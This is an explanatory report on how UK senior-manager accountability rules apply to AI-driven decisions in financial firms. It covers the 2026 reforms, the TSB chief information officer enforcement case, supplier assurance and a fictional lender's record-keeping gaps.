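# Assurance standards and personal accountability for AI decisions in regulated financial firms

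## Who is accountable when a financial firm uses AI to make a decision?

Financial regulators in the United Kingdom and a few other countries hold named executives personally accountable for parts of a firm's business. An executive responsible for lending is accountable for all of it, including the loan decisions that an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes or helps to make. As firms use AI for more of this work, regulators, firms and their lawyers have had to ask how such an executive could prove they were in control. One possible answer is an assurance standard, a published document that would set out what a competent examiner checks and what evidence counts. Another is a safe harbour, a provision that would protect people who met stated conditions from some or all of the consequences when something goes wrong. Both would add to the existing system of personal accountability, but no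 UK regulator has yet recognised either for AI.

Two regulators run that system. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and large investment firms. Both regulators supervise banks and insurers.

### The people behind a refused loan

Suppose a man applies for a loan on his bank's app and an AI system gives him a low score. An employee glances at the result and agrees with it, and the bank turns him down. Several people had a part in that refusal:

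- the head of retail lending, who decided to use the system and chose the score below which the bank refuses;
- the chief risk officer, whose staff approved the model and set limits on its use;
- the chief operations or technology officer, who runs the computers, the data feeds and the supplier contracts;
- the data scientists who trained and tested the scoring model;
- the outside company that sold the bank the underlying AI;
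- the employee who looked at the case and agreed.

None of them refused the loan alone. If it then emerges that the model had been marking down everyone who had recently changed jobs, for no good reason, the bank is accountable under UK law. One or more of the first three people may be too, because executives at that level usually hold roles that need a regulator's approval. The data scientists and the reviewing employee must meet basic standards of conduct, but they are not accountable for lending as a whole. The supplier is generally outside the regime, and buying from one does not shift the responsibility. The Bank of England's *DP5/22* (2022), a discussion paper on AI that the two regulators issued together, makes clear that their outsourcing rules also cover AI models from third parties.

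### How the Senior Managers Regime works

The Senior Managers Regime began in 2016 as "a response to the serious problems that emerged during the financial crisis" (PRA, *PS12/26*, 2026). It replaced the Approved Persons Regime, which those examining the crisis had found inadequate, according to Mondaq's *The King's Speech* (2026). In 2013, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had complained that senior bankers escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament wrote a lot of detail into the new law because confidence in the regulators was low at the time, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). The regime started with banks and was extended in stages to the rest of the sector by 2019 (FCA, *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review*, 2026).

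The UK's Senior Managers Regime is built on senior management functions, which are designated, numbered roles. The chief executive is SMF1, the chief risk officer SMF4, and the chief operations officer SMF24. Before someone takes up one of these roles, the firm checks that they are fit for it, and the regulator then approves the appointment. The regulators also publish a list of Prescribed Responsibilities, which are specific duties that a firm has to allocate to its senior managers. The FCA's main test is that the holder of each duty should be the most senior employee or officer responsible for managing the area it covers.

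Each senior manager has a Statement of Responsibilities, which sets out what that manager is accountable for. Larger firms also keep a management responsibilities map, which shows how the statements fit together and who reports to whom. In the loan example, a supervisor would probably want to see the map before any code, because it shows which manager's area the refusals fall in.

The Senior Managers Regime is one of three parts of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR), and the National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) describes the other two. Under the Certification Regime, a firm confirms every year that staff below the top level are fit for their roles if those roles could cause significant harm. The Conduct Rules are basic standards of behaviour for almost everyone in the firm, such as acting with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence. Senior managers have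 extra conduct rules, including one to take reasonable steps to control their area effectively and to oversee whatever they delegate.

A firm can be liable for an AI decision even when none of its senior managers is. If a bank's loan model treats customers unlawfully, the FCA can fine the bank without showing that any particular person was at fault. To act against the head of lending under the Duty of Responsibility, which comes from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA must show that the bank committed a breach, that the manager was responsible for the area where it happened, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it. It is hard to say what counts as reasonable steps for an AI system, and most of the later argument about standards and safe harbours comes from that question. The FCA can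 also act against a manager for personally breaking a conduct rule.

The regime is strict on paper, but its enforcement record is thin. Mondaq counts no cases under the Duty of Responsibility in the decade since the duty began. The PRA says the regime has made firms safer, and it may well have, through approvals, job descriptions and managers' fear of losing their careers. But senior managers who want to know how the test applies to an AI system have no decided cases to consult.

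The refused loan also falls under the Consumer Duty, which the FCA brought into force in July 2023 and which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid harm they could foresee and help customers pursue their financial objectives. They must also look at whether products suit the people who buy them, whether the price is fair, whether customers understand what they are told and whether they get support. The duty falls on the firm, but Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), a law firm's newsletter on the regime, points out that the FCA expects boards to oversee it and senior managers to take accountability for the outcomes customers experience. A bank therefore has to know how refused customers fare, because showing that its loan model works as designed is not a sufficient defence.

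### Why there is no senior manager for AI

In DP5/22, published in October 2022, the regulators asked who should ultimately be responsible for AI in a firm, and whether that should be one person or several. They considered creating a senior management function for AI, or a new Prescribed Responsibility that a firm would give to an existing senior manager. They also raised a more modest option, a certification function for staff who develop or deploy AI. The FCA already had a similar function for algorithmic trading, which covers people who approve a trading algorithm, approve changes to it or monitor whether it complies with the firm's obligations.

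IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, issued guidance that regulators should consider requiring firms to designate senior managers responsible for the development, testing, deployment and monitoring of AI. It wanted a suitably senior and knowledgeable person to sign off the first deployment and every substantial update, with accountability extending to models bought from outside. The UK regulators, however, thought that AI use had arguably not yet become material or pervasive enough to justify a new senior role for it.

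Most respondents opposed it. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), published a year later, summarises their reasons. Several argued that a firm has too many uses of AI for one person to own, and that existing responsibilities already covered AI or could do so with a line added to someone's Statement of Responsibilities. Many wanted accountability to stay with local owners in the business. Some objected that rules for a particular technology would depart from the regulators' practice of regulating activities regardless of the tools used. Two feared that the job would go to the chief operations officer and overburden that person.

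The minority thought that a dedicated responsibility would give firms an incentive to take accountability for AI seriously, and two respondents liked the idea of a single contact for the regulators. I think the majority's objection about local ownership withstands these arguments, because a head of lending can judge whether refusals are fair in a way that a central AI chief cannot. The case for local owners is weaker when one model serves lending, fraud and complaints, since each owner may assume that another is watching it. Respondents partly accepted this point. Some favoured a central committee to approve AI alongside local owners, and several asked the regulators to clarify where accountability for AI outcomes sits within a firm.

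FS2/23 announced no decision. Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA publishes feedback statement on artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2023) noted that it neither contained nor signalled any policy proposals. The regulators never created the role, and by 2026 the idea had little support left among firms. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA's board, reported that no firm had argued for changing the accountability model, though many were considering how to keep complying with it as automation increases.

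Whoever is already responsible for an area of the firm is therefore accountable for the AI used in it. Hogan Lovells' *2024-2025 Global AI Trends Guide* assigns technology systems to the chief operations function and the overall management of risk controls to the chief risk function. The head of the business that makes a decision is responsible for the decision itself. For the refused loan, three Statements of Responsibilities could each plausibly cover part of the model, and possibly none would mention it. The regulators accepted in DP5/22 that the right person would vary with a firm's structure, its risks and where it uses AI.

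Hogan Lovells points out that the rules do not require "core" or "limited scope" firms, the FCA's terms for smaller and simpler firms, to have chief operations and chief risk functions. A small lender that buys a credit model may therefore have no approved executive for either technology or risk. The chief executive or another director is then accountable for both, often with less technical help than a bank would have.

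The FCA has maintained this position. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told Parliament's Treasury Committee on 13 October 2026 that the regulator was not asking for new powers over AI. Six days later Jessica Rusu, its chief data officer, said senior managers were personally responsible for AI systems, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

### What the 2026 reforms changed

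While firms were asking how the regime applies to AI, the government was trying to reduce its administrative burden. The Treasury and the two regulators aim to halve that burden, and they split the work into two phases.

Phase 1 needed no new law. The FCA's policy statement PS26/6 and the PRA's PS12/26 appeared on 22 April 2026, and the changes took effect on 24 April and 10 July. Most are administrative. A firm that unexpectedly loses a senior manager now has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement, whereas previously it had to obtain approval within that time. Criminal records checks stay valid for six months instead of three. A change that affects AI more directly gives firms up to six months to send the regulator an updated Statement of Responsibilities. A bank could move its loan model from one executive's area to another's in January and not tell the regulator until the summer,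 so the firm's own record of who was responsible for the model, and when, matters more.

Phase 2 depends on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which the government introduced in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026. Simmons & Simmons call it largely an enabling Bill. It would remove much of the regime's detail from the 2000 Act, including the Certification Regime and the requirement for Statements of Responsibilities, and let the regulators decide what to put in their own rules. For some senior roles, a firm would notify the regulator of an appointment without waiting for approval.

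The Financial Services and Markets Bill is not yet law. Peers discussed FCA rules on AI during its Lords committee stage, which ended on 8 July (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The Bill has since cleared the Lords, and MPs gave it a second reading on 10 November, according to RUSI's think-tank commentary *Same Risk, Different Letterhead?* (2026). The stages after second reading are committee stage, report stage and third reading in the Commons, then consideration of amendments and Royal Assent (UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026)).

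On 22 October 2026 the regulators published proposals for the rules they would make once the Bill passes. According to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026), they are taking comments until 22 January 2027 and aim to publish final rules by 30 June, with implementation about six months later. Three of the proposals would affect accountability for AI decisions.

The FCA would abolish SMF18, the "other overall responsibility" function, which is for executives who run an area that no other senior manager covers. A firm whose head of data or AI holds this function would have to give the responsibility to someone else, probably further from the work. To make this easier, the FCA would let firms rely more on delegation and management layers to demonstrate accountability, according to A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026).

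The Certification Regime, which covers around 139,000 people, would end. This would also remove the basis for the AI certification function that the regulators suggested in 2022. Firms would still have to employ competent people to build and run their models, but nobody would certify those people each year.

Firms would also stop sending revised Statements of Responsibilities and responsibilities maps to the regulators, but would have to keep current versions themselves (Katten, *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms*, 2026).

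The proposed reforms would cut the paperwork around accountability but leave the core of the regime unchanged, including a senior manager's exposure for a bad AI decision. Chief executives, finance chiefs and chairs would still need approval. Those who move to notification, such as the head of internal audit, would remain senior managers under the same Duty of Responsibility and conduct rules. The firm's own liability would not change. The published summaries of the proposals do not include a senior role for AI.

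### Personal accountability in other countries

Only a few countries have a standalone regime of this kind, and according to Mondaq, none has fully copied the British one. The table shows four of these regimes as first introduced.

| Country | Instrument and start | Whom the firm names | What it means for that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Individual Accountability Framework Act 2023; rules for senior executives from July 2024, for banks, most insurers and some investment firms | Holders of senior roles that need central bank approval, each with a statement of responsibilities | A legal duty to take reasonable steps; the central bank can fine the individual |
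| Australia | Financial Accountability Regime Act 2023; banks from March 2024, insurers and pension trustees from March 2025 | "Accountable persons", whom the firm registers with the regulators | A duty to take reasonable steps; risk of disqualification and loss of deferred pay |
| Singapore | Guidelines on Individual Accountability and Conduct, from September 2021 | Senior managers in charge of core functions | No offence in departing from the guidelines, but it can lower the regulator's assessment of the firm |
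| Hong Kong | Managers-In-Charge regime for licensed securities firms, from April 2017 | A manager for each of eight core functions, including information technology | No new liability; it identifies whom the regulator can pursue under existing law |

Ireland's regime is the closest to the UK's and also uses statements of responsibilities and responsibilities maps. Singapore and Hong Kong rely on firms to name the people responsible, but create no new penalties for those people. None of the four regimes had a role for AI when introduced. Hong Kong requires even a small licensed firm to name someone responsible for information technology, though one person may hold several of the functions. The small UK lender with a bought-in credit model has no equivalent duty.

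### Accountability, control and proof

Discussions of AI and senior managers often run together being accountable, having been in control and being able to prove it.

The head of lending is accountable for the loan model, even if she has never seen it, because the bank has put lending in her Statement of Responsibilities. Her control over the model depends on whether she understands roughly how it reaches its scores, would hear that refusals had jumped, and could stop it the same afternoon. If the supplier changed the underlying AI overnight without telling anyone, she would still be accountable for the model the next day without being in control of it.

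An executive's ability to show that she was in control of an AI system depends on the records that survive. If she spotted a problem and had the model switched off within the hour, but nobody wrote it down, she will struggle to prove it two years later. A manager may also have a thick file of approvals for a system that they could not in practice have challenged. In an enforcement case the regulator must prove the failure, so strictly the executive need not prove anything. But supervisors ask questions long before any case, and without records she will have little to answer them with.

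These gaps widen as a system does more by itself. Mills describes a range of human roles that ends with the observer, who watches while AI acts continuously within agreed limits. On Simmons & Simmons' reading of the review, it is likely still clear who is accountable when humans are observers, but the accountable person finds it harder to exercise that accountability and hard to prove meaningful human control.

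## What must a senior manager do to have taken "reasonable steps" over AI?

Sections 66A and 66B of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 set out the Duty of Responsibility in almost the same words, the first for the FCA and the second for the PRA. Under either section, the regulator must establish three things before it can discipline a senior manager.

The firm must have breached a regulatory requirement. One wrong decision by a loan model is not necessarily a breach. For the refused loan, the FCA would have to find, for example, that the bank had breached the Consumer Duty or had run the model without adequate controls. If the bank noticed the fault quickly and put things right for the affected customers, it may have complied with its duties, in which case its senior managers would not be liable under this test.

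The breach must have occurred in a part of the business that the manager was responsible for at the time. The FCA starts with the Statement of Responsibilities and the responsibilities map, but its guidance also covers how the firm worked in practice, as shown by minutes, emails and interviews. A head of lending is therefore not exempt just because her statement never mentions AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks a manager is also unlikely to avoid responsibility by pointing to the executives in charge of IT and risk. Several managers may be liable for the same failure, each for their own area.

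The manager is liable only if she also failed to take reasonable steps to stop the breach from occurring or continuing. The FCA's guidance compares her with a competent manager in the same job, at the same time and in the same circumstances. She does not need a data scientist's expertise, and facts that emerged only later should not count against her. Because the test covers breaches that continue, a manager who was right to approve a model in March may still be liable for leaving it running in June.

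The regulators can also use the conduct rules, one of which requires a senior manager to take reasonable steps to ensure that her part of the business complies with regulatory requirements. Under the FCA's conduct code (COCON), a person breaks a rule only if she is personally culpable, meaning that she acted deliberately or her conduct fell below the standard that was reasonable in all the circumstances.

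### Who has to prove it

The regulator must show that each of the three points is more likely than not to be true. A manager who disputes the result can take it to the Upper Tribunal, which considers the case afresh.

Parliament first put the burden of proof on senior bankers, as the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had recommended. Under the "presumption of responsibility" in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, once a regulator had shown a breach in a banker's area, the banker would have been guilty of misconduct unless she could satisfy the regulator that she had taken reasonable steps.

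In October 2015 the Treasury announced that it would drop the presumption because it was about to extend the regime to tens of thousands of smaller firms and thought a reversed burden of proof would be disproportionate for them. The Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 replaced the presumption with the current duty, which took effect in May 2016. Andrew Bailey, then head of the PRA, supported the change and said it made little difference to the substance of the regime.

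That may be true of most banking failures, where emails and minutes show who decided what. The difference could be greater with AI. Under the presumption, a head of lending who could not explain why her model had refused a group of customers would probably have lost her case. Under the present duty, the FCA has to identify a step that a competent head of lending would have taken and she missed. An opaque model makes that step harder to identify, for the FCA as well as for her.

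### The factors, as questions about a loan model

Each regulator publishes the factors it weighs, but neither lists steps that guarantee compliance. The FCA's longest list is in section 6.2 of its Decision Procedure and Penalties manual (DEPP). Chapter 3 of COCON has a shorter general list, and chapter 4 gives examples of conduct that would break each rule. The PRA's equivalent is supervisory statement SS28/15. The lists overlap heavily, and the table below merges their main factors and turns each into a question that a head of lending might face about the model that refused the loan.

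| What the regulators weigh | The question about the loan model |
|---|---|
| Whether the manager considered the available information with care and reached a reasonable conclusion | Did she read the test results before approving the model, and did they support approval? |
| The nature, scale and complexity of the business | How many applications does the model decide, and how badly can one error hurt a customer? |
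| What she knew, or should have known, about regulators' concerns | Had the FCA warned lenders about unexplained refusals? |
| Whether she understood her area, and sought explanations and independent expert opinion where she was no expert | Can she say roughly what drives a refusal, and has anyone other than the builders examined the model? |
| Whether she reviewed the controls on taking up the job and monitored them afterwards | When she inherited the model, did she ask who had last tested it? |
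| Whether she delegated to someone with the skill, seniority and time for the task, and oversaw that person | Who watches the model from day to day, and can that person have it switched off? |
| Whether reporting lines were clear and worked | If refusals jump on a Monday, who tells her, and when? |
| Whether she questioned the management information she received | Do her monthly figures separate different kinds of customer, or give only an average? |
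| Whether she dealt promptly with actual or suspected problems | How long did it take to get from the first odd complaints to a correction? |
| Whether the firm had adequate procedures and she followed them | Did the model go through the bank's approval process, and did the supplier's later updates? |
| Whether she informed herself before taking part in a collective decision | Did she read the paper before the AI committee voted? |
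| Whether she let the business expand without assessing the risks | Did the bank test the model again before using it for mortgages? |
| Whether the area had enough resources | Can the team that checks models keep up with the number in use? |
| Whether there was an orderly handover | Did her predecessor tell her about the model's known faults? |

The regulators do not weight these factors or set a pass mark. They wrote the lists with people and departments in mind, so it is unclear how delegation applies to AI. The conduct rule on delegation requires a manager to choose an appropriate person and oversee how that person carries out the responsibility. A loan model does the work that underwriters used to do, but it is not a person and cannot hold a responsibility. The natural reading is that the head of lending delegates running the model to a member of staff, and that the model is one of the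 systems she has to control. She would then need to satisfy herself about both the employee and the model.

The factor on understanding causes the most difficulty. At the Treasury Committee's hearing on AI in finance on 15 October 2025, David Geale, the FCA's executive director of payments and digital finance, said that "'I did not understand it' is not a defence". He said a firm should understand either what it is deploying or what it is seeking to achieve. The second option helps managers a good deal, because a head of lending can know what fair refusals look like without knowing how a neural network produces a score.

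Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, told the hearing that nobody fully understands what goes on inside such models. He wanted understanding to rise with the stakes and to be "almost full" for a material risk. Applied strictly, that standard would rule out some of the most consequential uses, but Hall said firms can limit the risk in other ways, by restricting what the model does, testing it, checking for surprises, comparing it with a simplified version of itself and installing a kill switch.

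Few managers are close to that level. Tom Mutton, a Bank of England director, told the committee that in the regulators' joint survey only 34% of firms' management felt they fully understood the models they used. The FCA does not expect its own supervisors to read the code either. Geale said they would look at the system's intended purpose, outputs and controls, along with complaints and sales trends. He said the FCA had already taken enforcement action against a high-cost lender that did not adequately understand its own algorithm, though he knew of no such intervention specifically over AI.

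### What TSB's chief information officer failed to check

The most useful worked example of reasonable steps in technology is a bank's IT migration that did not involve AI. In April 2018 TSB, a UK retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its accounts from the computer platform of its former parent, Lloyds, to a new one. SABIS, the technology arm of TSB's new Spanish owner, Sabadell, had built the new platform and was to run it. The data moved successfully, but many customers could not reach their accounts online, by telephone or in branches. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took TSB about eight months to resolve fully. The PRA fined the bank £18.9 million, reduced from £27 million because it settled.

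In April 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer. His Statement of Responsibilities covered the bank's technology and the design and management of the move, and he was responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) details what he relied on.

The main item was a letter from SABIS dated 5 April 2018, about two weeks before the move. In it, SABIS reported on tests and said it was confident that the platform would be ready, although some tests remained. It also reported confirmations from subcontractors. SABIS considered four subcontractors critical. It had asked them for confirmation only the day before the letter, and three had replied. The fourth replied on 10 April, the day TSB's board met to decide whether to give up its fallback, a copy of the old Lloyds platform. All but one of the confirmations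 carried caveats about unfinished tests or tasks. TSB did not receive the confirmations themselves at the time.

On 17 April, Abarca attested in writing to the board that SABIS was prepared and that the board could rely on its confirmation. He covered this in one paragraph and did not attach the confirmation letter, which was in an electronic data room but not in the board's papers. The bank went ahead that weekend.

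The PRA found that Abarca had not checked whether SABIS had critically assessed what its subcontractors told it. He had not asked for an updated confirmation, although he knew when the letters arrived that tests were outstanding. He had also failed to ensure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after earlier warnings. Some services, including mobile banking and cash machines, had moved to the new platform early and had problems there. In October 2017, a report that Abarca helped to write found that testing had missed some faults and that recovery had been too slow. The same month, the chief risk officer raised a concern with the board that TSB still could not see the full risk in the services SABIS would provide.

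TSB had a grid of assurance questions with evidence filed behind each answer, and outside consultants had written more than 40 reports. The memorandum recommending the move ran to 972 pages and included opinions from the risk and internal audit teams. The PRA accepted that Abarca had been instrumental in postponing an earlier date, and that he and the bank had always intended to move only when they were ready. It still found against him, because he was responsible for judging whether the supplier was ready and had relied on a statement of good intentions.

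The PRA concluded that his conduct "fell outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position. That wording leaves managers some discretion, since two competent executives may handle the same risk differently and both act reasonably. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. It set the penalty at £116,600, 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, and cut it by 30% to £81,620 because he settled.

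The case is a limited guide for two reasons. The PRA acted under Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, not the Duty of Responsibility, although both depend on whether the manager took reasonable steps. Abarca also settled, so no tribunal has tested the PRA's reasoning. Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* (2023) describes the case as the first enforcement action against a senior manager for breaking the Senior Manager Conduct Rules.

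### What carries over to an AI supplier

Suppose the bank buys its loan model from a software supplier, which built it on a large AI developer's model and runs it in a cloud provider's data centres. Before launch, the supplier writes to say that the model is accurate and fair. After the Abarca case, the responsible manager should treat the letter as a starting point. She needs to know which tests the supplier has finished, whether they used data from customers like the bank's own, and what failed. She also needs to know whether the supplier examined the AI developer's assurances or simply passed them on.

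The PRA's reasoning about contracts also applies to AI. Abarca could not rely on the subcontractors' contracts conforming to the outsourcing rules, because the bank's oversight had to meet them in practice. A clause that gives the bank the right to audit an AI supplier does little to protect a manager who never uses it. Problems in a pilot should lead to a formal reassessment of the supplier, as the trouble with TSB's early services should have done. Familiarity with a supplier does not replace assessment. Abarca had run SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB, and the PRA held that an outsourcing arrangement within a group needs the same careful assessment as any other.

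Other parts of the case are harder to apply to AI. TSB's move happened over one weekend, so somebody could ask whether the platform was ready on that date. An AI service may change many times after launch, and the supplier may not announce every change. Mutton told MPs that understanding when a model has changed is one of the hardest parts of the problem. A confirmation that was accurate in April could be out of date by July, so the manager needs a way to hear about changes and a trigger for testing again.

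Testing an AI model also differs from testing a banking platform. An engineer can finish a load test on the platform and report whether it handled the load. Tests of an AI model produce error rates, and a model that performs well across 10,000 past applications can still go wrong on a kind of applicant that was rare among them. So the manager has to decide what error rate she will accept and who bears the errors, and cannot discharge her duty by waiting for testing to finish.

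TSB could reasonably have demanded more from SABIS, which belonged to the same group, but a small lender has little leverage over a large AI developer. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard warns that detailed due diligence on a proprietary "black box" tool may not be realistic. If so, a manager might do everything in her power and still know little about the model.

The regulators' evidence to the committee suggests a partial way round this. Jessica Rusu described testing a model by its inputs and outputs, which a bank can do without knowing the supplier's secrets. The bank can run the tool on past applications, compare the results with its own decisions and look for groups that fare worse. If the tests don't give enough assurance for a high-stakes use, the manager can still limit the tool to less important work or decline to buy it. A regulator may well argue that doing so was the reasonable step.

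### A tool that works in 95% of cases

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard has published a hypothetical in which a senior manager approves an AI tool that tested well and sped up decisions in a pilot. Advisers have warned her that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly because of limits in the technology that nobody can yet remove. Her firm puts imperfect safeguards in place. Average processing time falls from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the customer gets the same outcome as before, much faster, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but accepts that the point is arguable under the present regime.

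In her favour, she tested the tool, took advice and put safeguards in place, all of which are on the regulators' lists. The law does not require perfection, and Mutton told MPs that it would be "impossible to get to a zero-error approach". Keeping the old process also had a drawback, because a month's delay harms someone waiting on an insurance claim after a house fire. If a range of responses is reasonable, a competent manager could have weighed these benefits and risks and launched the tool.

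The case against her begins with the warning that the tool would sometimes fail. This made the harm foreseeable, and the Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid foreseeable harm. In the hypothetical, the tool also brings no gain in accuracy. It reaches the same result as the old process in 95% of cases, mistakes included, and does badly in the rest. She therefore accepted serious harm to a minority of customers in exchange for quicker answers for most. A speed trial is weak evidence for that trade, and a regulator would want to know what "tested well" meant and whether the pilot measured outcomes at all.

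The warning also makes her decision deliberate in one sense, and whether conduct was deliberate matters under the FCA's code. The more sensible reading is that "deliberate" refers to knowingly doing wrong, since a literal reading would cover nearly every approval. The case would then depend on whether her approval, and what she did afterwards, fell below a reasonable standard.

One fact missing from the hypothetical would probably help settle the question: whether anyone could have identified the risky cases in advance. If most failures involved applicants with irregular incomes, for example, the firm could have sent those cases to staff and kept most of the gain in speed. A manager who left out such an easy precaution would struggle to defend herself. If the failures were scattered at random, that precaution would not have been available. Her only real choice would have been whether to launch,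 which would depend on how serious the harm was and how much the delay had been hurting people.

The other is how long the tool ran before she acted. Suppose it decides 100,000 cases a year, or about 400 each working day. At a 5% failure rate, it harms 20 people a day. If the firm's checks find the pattern within a week, about 100 customers need redress. If nobody notices for three months, about 1,200 do. Her decision to approve the tool may have been reasonable even if letting the failures continue for three months was not. The old process took a month to reach a decision, which gave staff time to catch mistakes, so a tool that decides in two days needs faster monitoring.

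The firm could be liable whether or not the manager took reasonable steps, since a failure on this scale may breach the Consumer Duty. Under the present regime, the manager cannot establish in advance that her steps are reasonable, though a safe harbour might allow this.

### Parliament's request for a clearer test

Respondents to DP5/22 thought the existing regime was sufficient for AI, but the evidence MPs gathered in 2025 was less reassuring. According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary, some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of complex and opaque tools, particularly the risk of harm to consumers. The committee also appears to have heard that unclear standards and fear of personal liability may be holding back AI adoption in some areas.

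The regulators' witnesses described the same fear as a benefit. Dame Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, asked how the FCA would spot a fault in a model that keeps learning. Geale replied that firms were moving cautiously because "somebody is on the hook through the senior managers regime". Personal liability probably makes firms careful. But that caution could come from managers who understand the risks or from managers who do not know what the law expects of them, and only the first kind reliably protects customers. Geale said that with around 50,000 firms to regulate, he could never be confident that everyone understood the risks.

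The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, concluded that the FCA and PRA were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and on accountability for harm caused through its use, including the level of assurance expected from senior managers. The regulators' lists include seeking expert advice or assurance where appropriate, but they do not specify how much is enough, who should provide it or whether a supplier's own testing can count.

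The committee published the replies on 16 April as its *7th Special Report* (2026). Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge that the Bank had taken a "wait and see" approach (Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The Treasury said that existing rules already require firms to manage technology risks, including those from AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that the Bank intended to build on its model risk principles for banks during 2026, and that the FCA referred to its 2024 AI Update, which explains how the Consumer Duty and the SM&CR apply to AI.

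According to Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*, the FCA said its approach had deliberately "steered away from traditional methods of rules and guidance" because AI was changing so fast, and promised to share examples of best practice instead. Rusu had made a similar case at the hearing, saying that the FCA might already have been reconsidering any rule it had written earlier. For example, she said, a rule-maker might once have barred AI from credit decisions, but the FCA had since seen customers do better with it.

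That is a good argument against rules about particular technologies, but a weaker one against the guidance the committee wanted. The FCA already publishes a long list of factors in DEPP, and almost every entry would apply unchanged to a model built next year. The FCA could explain in the same general terms when a manager may rely on a supplier's tests and when she needs an independent examination. A better objection is that managers would treat any such statement as a checklist and do nothing beyond it, a risk that TSB's 972-page memorandum illustrates.

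The FCA published its promised examples in October 2026, but they create no new regulatory expectations, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). A head of lending who has a supplier's test report still has to judge for herself whether it is enough.

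## What records can show that a named person was in control?

A head of lending who relies on a supplier's test report may have to justify that years later, when the supplier has replaced the model and the people who ran it have left. The records that would help her fall into three layers:

- the decision: the data that went in, the versions of the model and of its prompt (the written instructions a firm gives a language model), the output, the reasons given, what any member of staff did, and the time of each step;
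- the system: its purpose, approval, test results and limits, and the history of its monitoring, changes and incidents;
- the person: what the senior manager heard, asked, decided and followed up, each entry dated when it happened.

This way of sorting evidence has no legal status, but the weaknesses the FCA described in October 2026 fit it fairly well. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation. Others worked out who should deal with problems only after deploying the tools. The FCA's examples also cover AI that a firm buys or that comes embedded in another system (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking*, 2026).

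### A disputed refusal at Tarnbrook

Tarnbrook, a fictional mid-sized UK lender, makes personal loans and takes no deposits, so the FCA supervises it and the PRA does not. It receives about 5,000 applications a month. Its AI comes from a software supplier and has two parts. A language model, which the supplier rents from a large AI developer, reads each applicant's bank statements and turns them into figures such as income, card use and time in the current job. A scoring model then converts the figures into a score.

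Applicants who score 600 or more get the loan. For the rest, a member of staff sees the score and a short explanation drafted by the language model, then confirms or overturns the refusal. The head of lending sits on Tarnbrook's board and is the senior manager responsible for the whole process.

On 10 March 2026 a Mr Pryce applied for £6,000. He scored 540 and the reviewer confirmed the refusal. In September he asked why and received the drafted explanation, which cited a recent change of job. He had worked for the same company for nine years, and he complained. His employer had switched payroll providers in February, so his salary arrived under a different name, and the language model treated this as a change of employer. An investigator who asked Tarnbrook for its file would find the following.

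| Record | What Tarnbrook holds | The gap |
|---|---|---|
| Decision: inputs | The figures that reached the scoring model, including "1 month in job" | Tarnbrook deleted the bank statement after 90 days |
| Decision: versions | "Scorer 7.2, Reader 4" | The language model behind "Reader 4" changed on 2 March; nobody saved the prompt |
| Decision: output | A score of 540 against a cut-off of 600 | None |
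| Decision: reasons | "Recent change of job and irregular income" | Nothing shows what actually lowered the score |
| Decision: human action and time | "Confirmed", a staff number, 38 seconds after opening | No note of what the reviewer checked |
| System: approval and limits | A paper from June 2025 approving loans up to £5,000 | Somebody raised the limit in January without a paper |
| System: tests | The supplier's report, and Tarnbrook's own run on 8,000 past applications | Nobody repeated the run after 2 March |
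| System: monitoring | The monthly refusal rate | No breakdown by reason for refusal |
| System: changes and incidents | The supplier's release notes; an empty incident register | No note for 2 March; staff closed two similar complaints as one-off mistakes |
| Person: heard | A March report showing refusals up from 30% to 31% | An analyst's email about a jump in "new job" cases stopped at the operations manager |
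| Person: asked | April minutes: "AI report noted" | No question from the head of lending |
| Person: decided and followed up | Her signature on the June 2025 paper | Nothing since |

### Reconstructing the decision and the system

A good test of a decision record is whether someone else could run the decision again and get the same result. Tarnbrook passes for the scoring model, because it kept the figures and the version number, but fails for the language model, which made the mistake. Mr Pryce can supply his own copy of the statement, but the model that read it in March has since changed. Even the same model can produce different readings of one statement on different runs, so a firm needs to keep the reading as well as the means of producing it.

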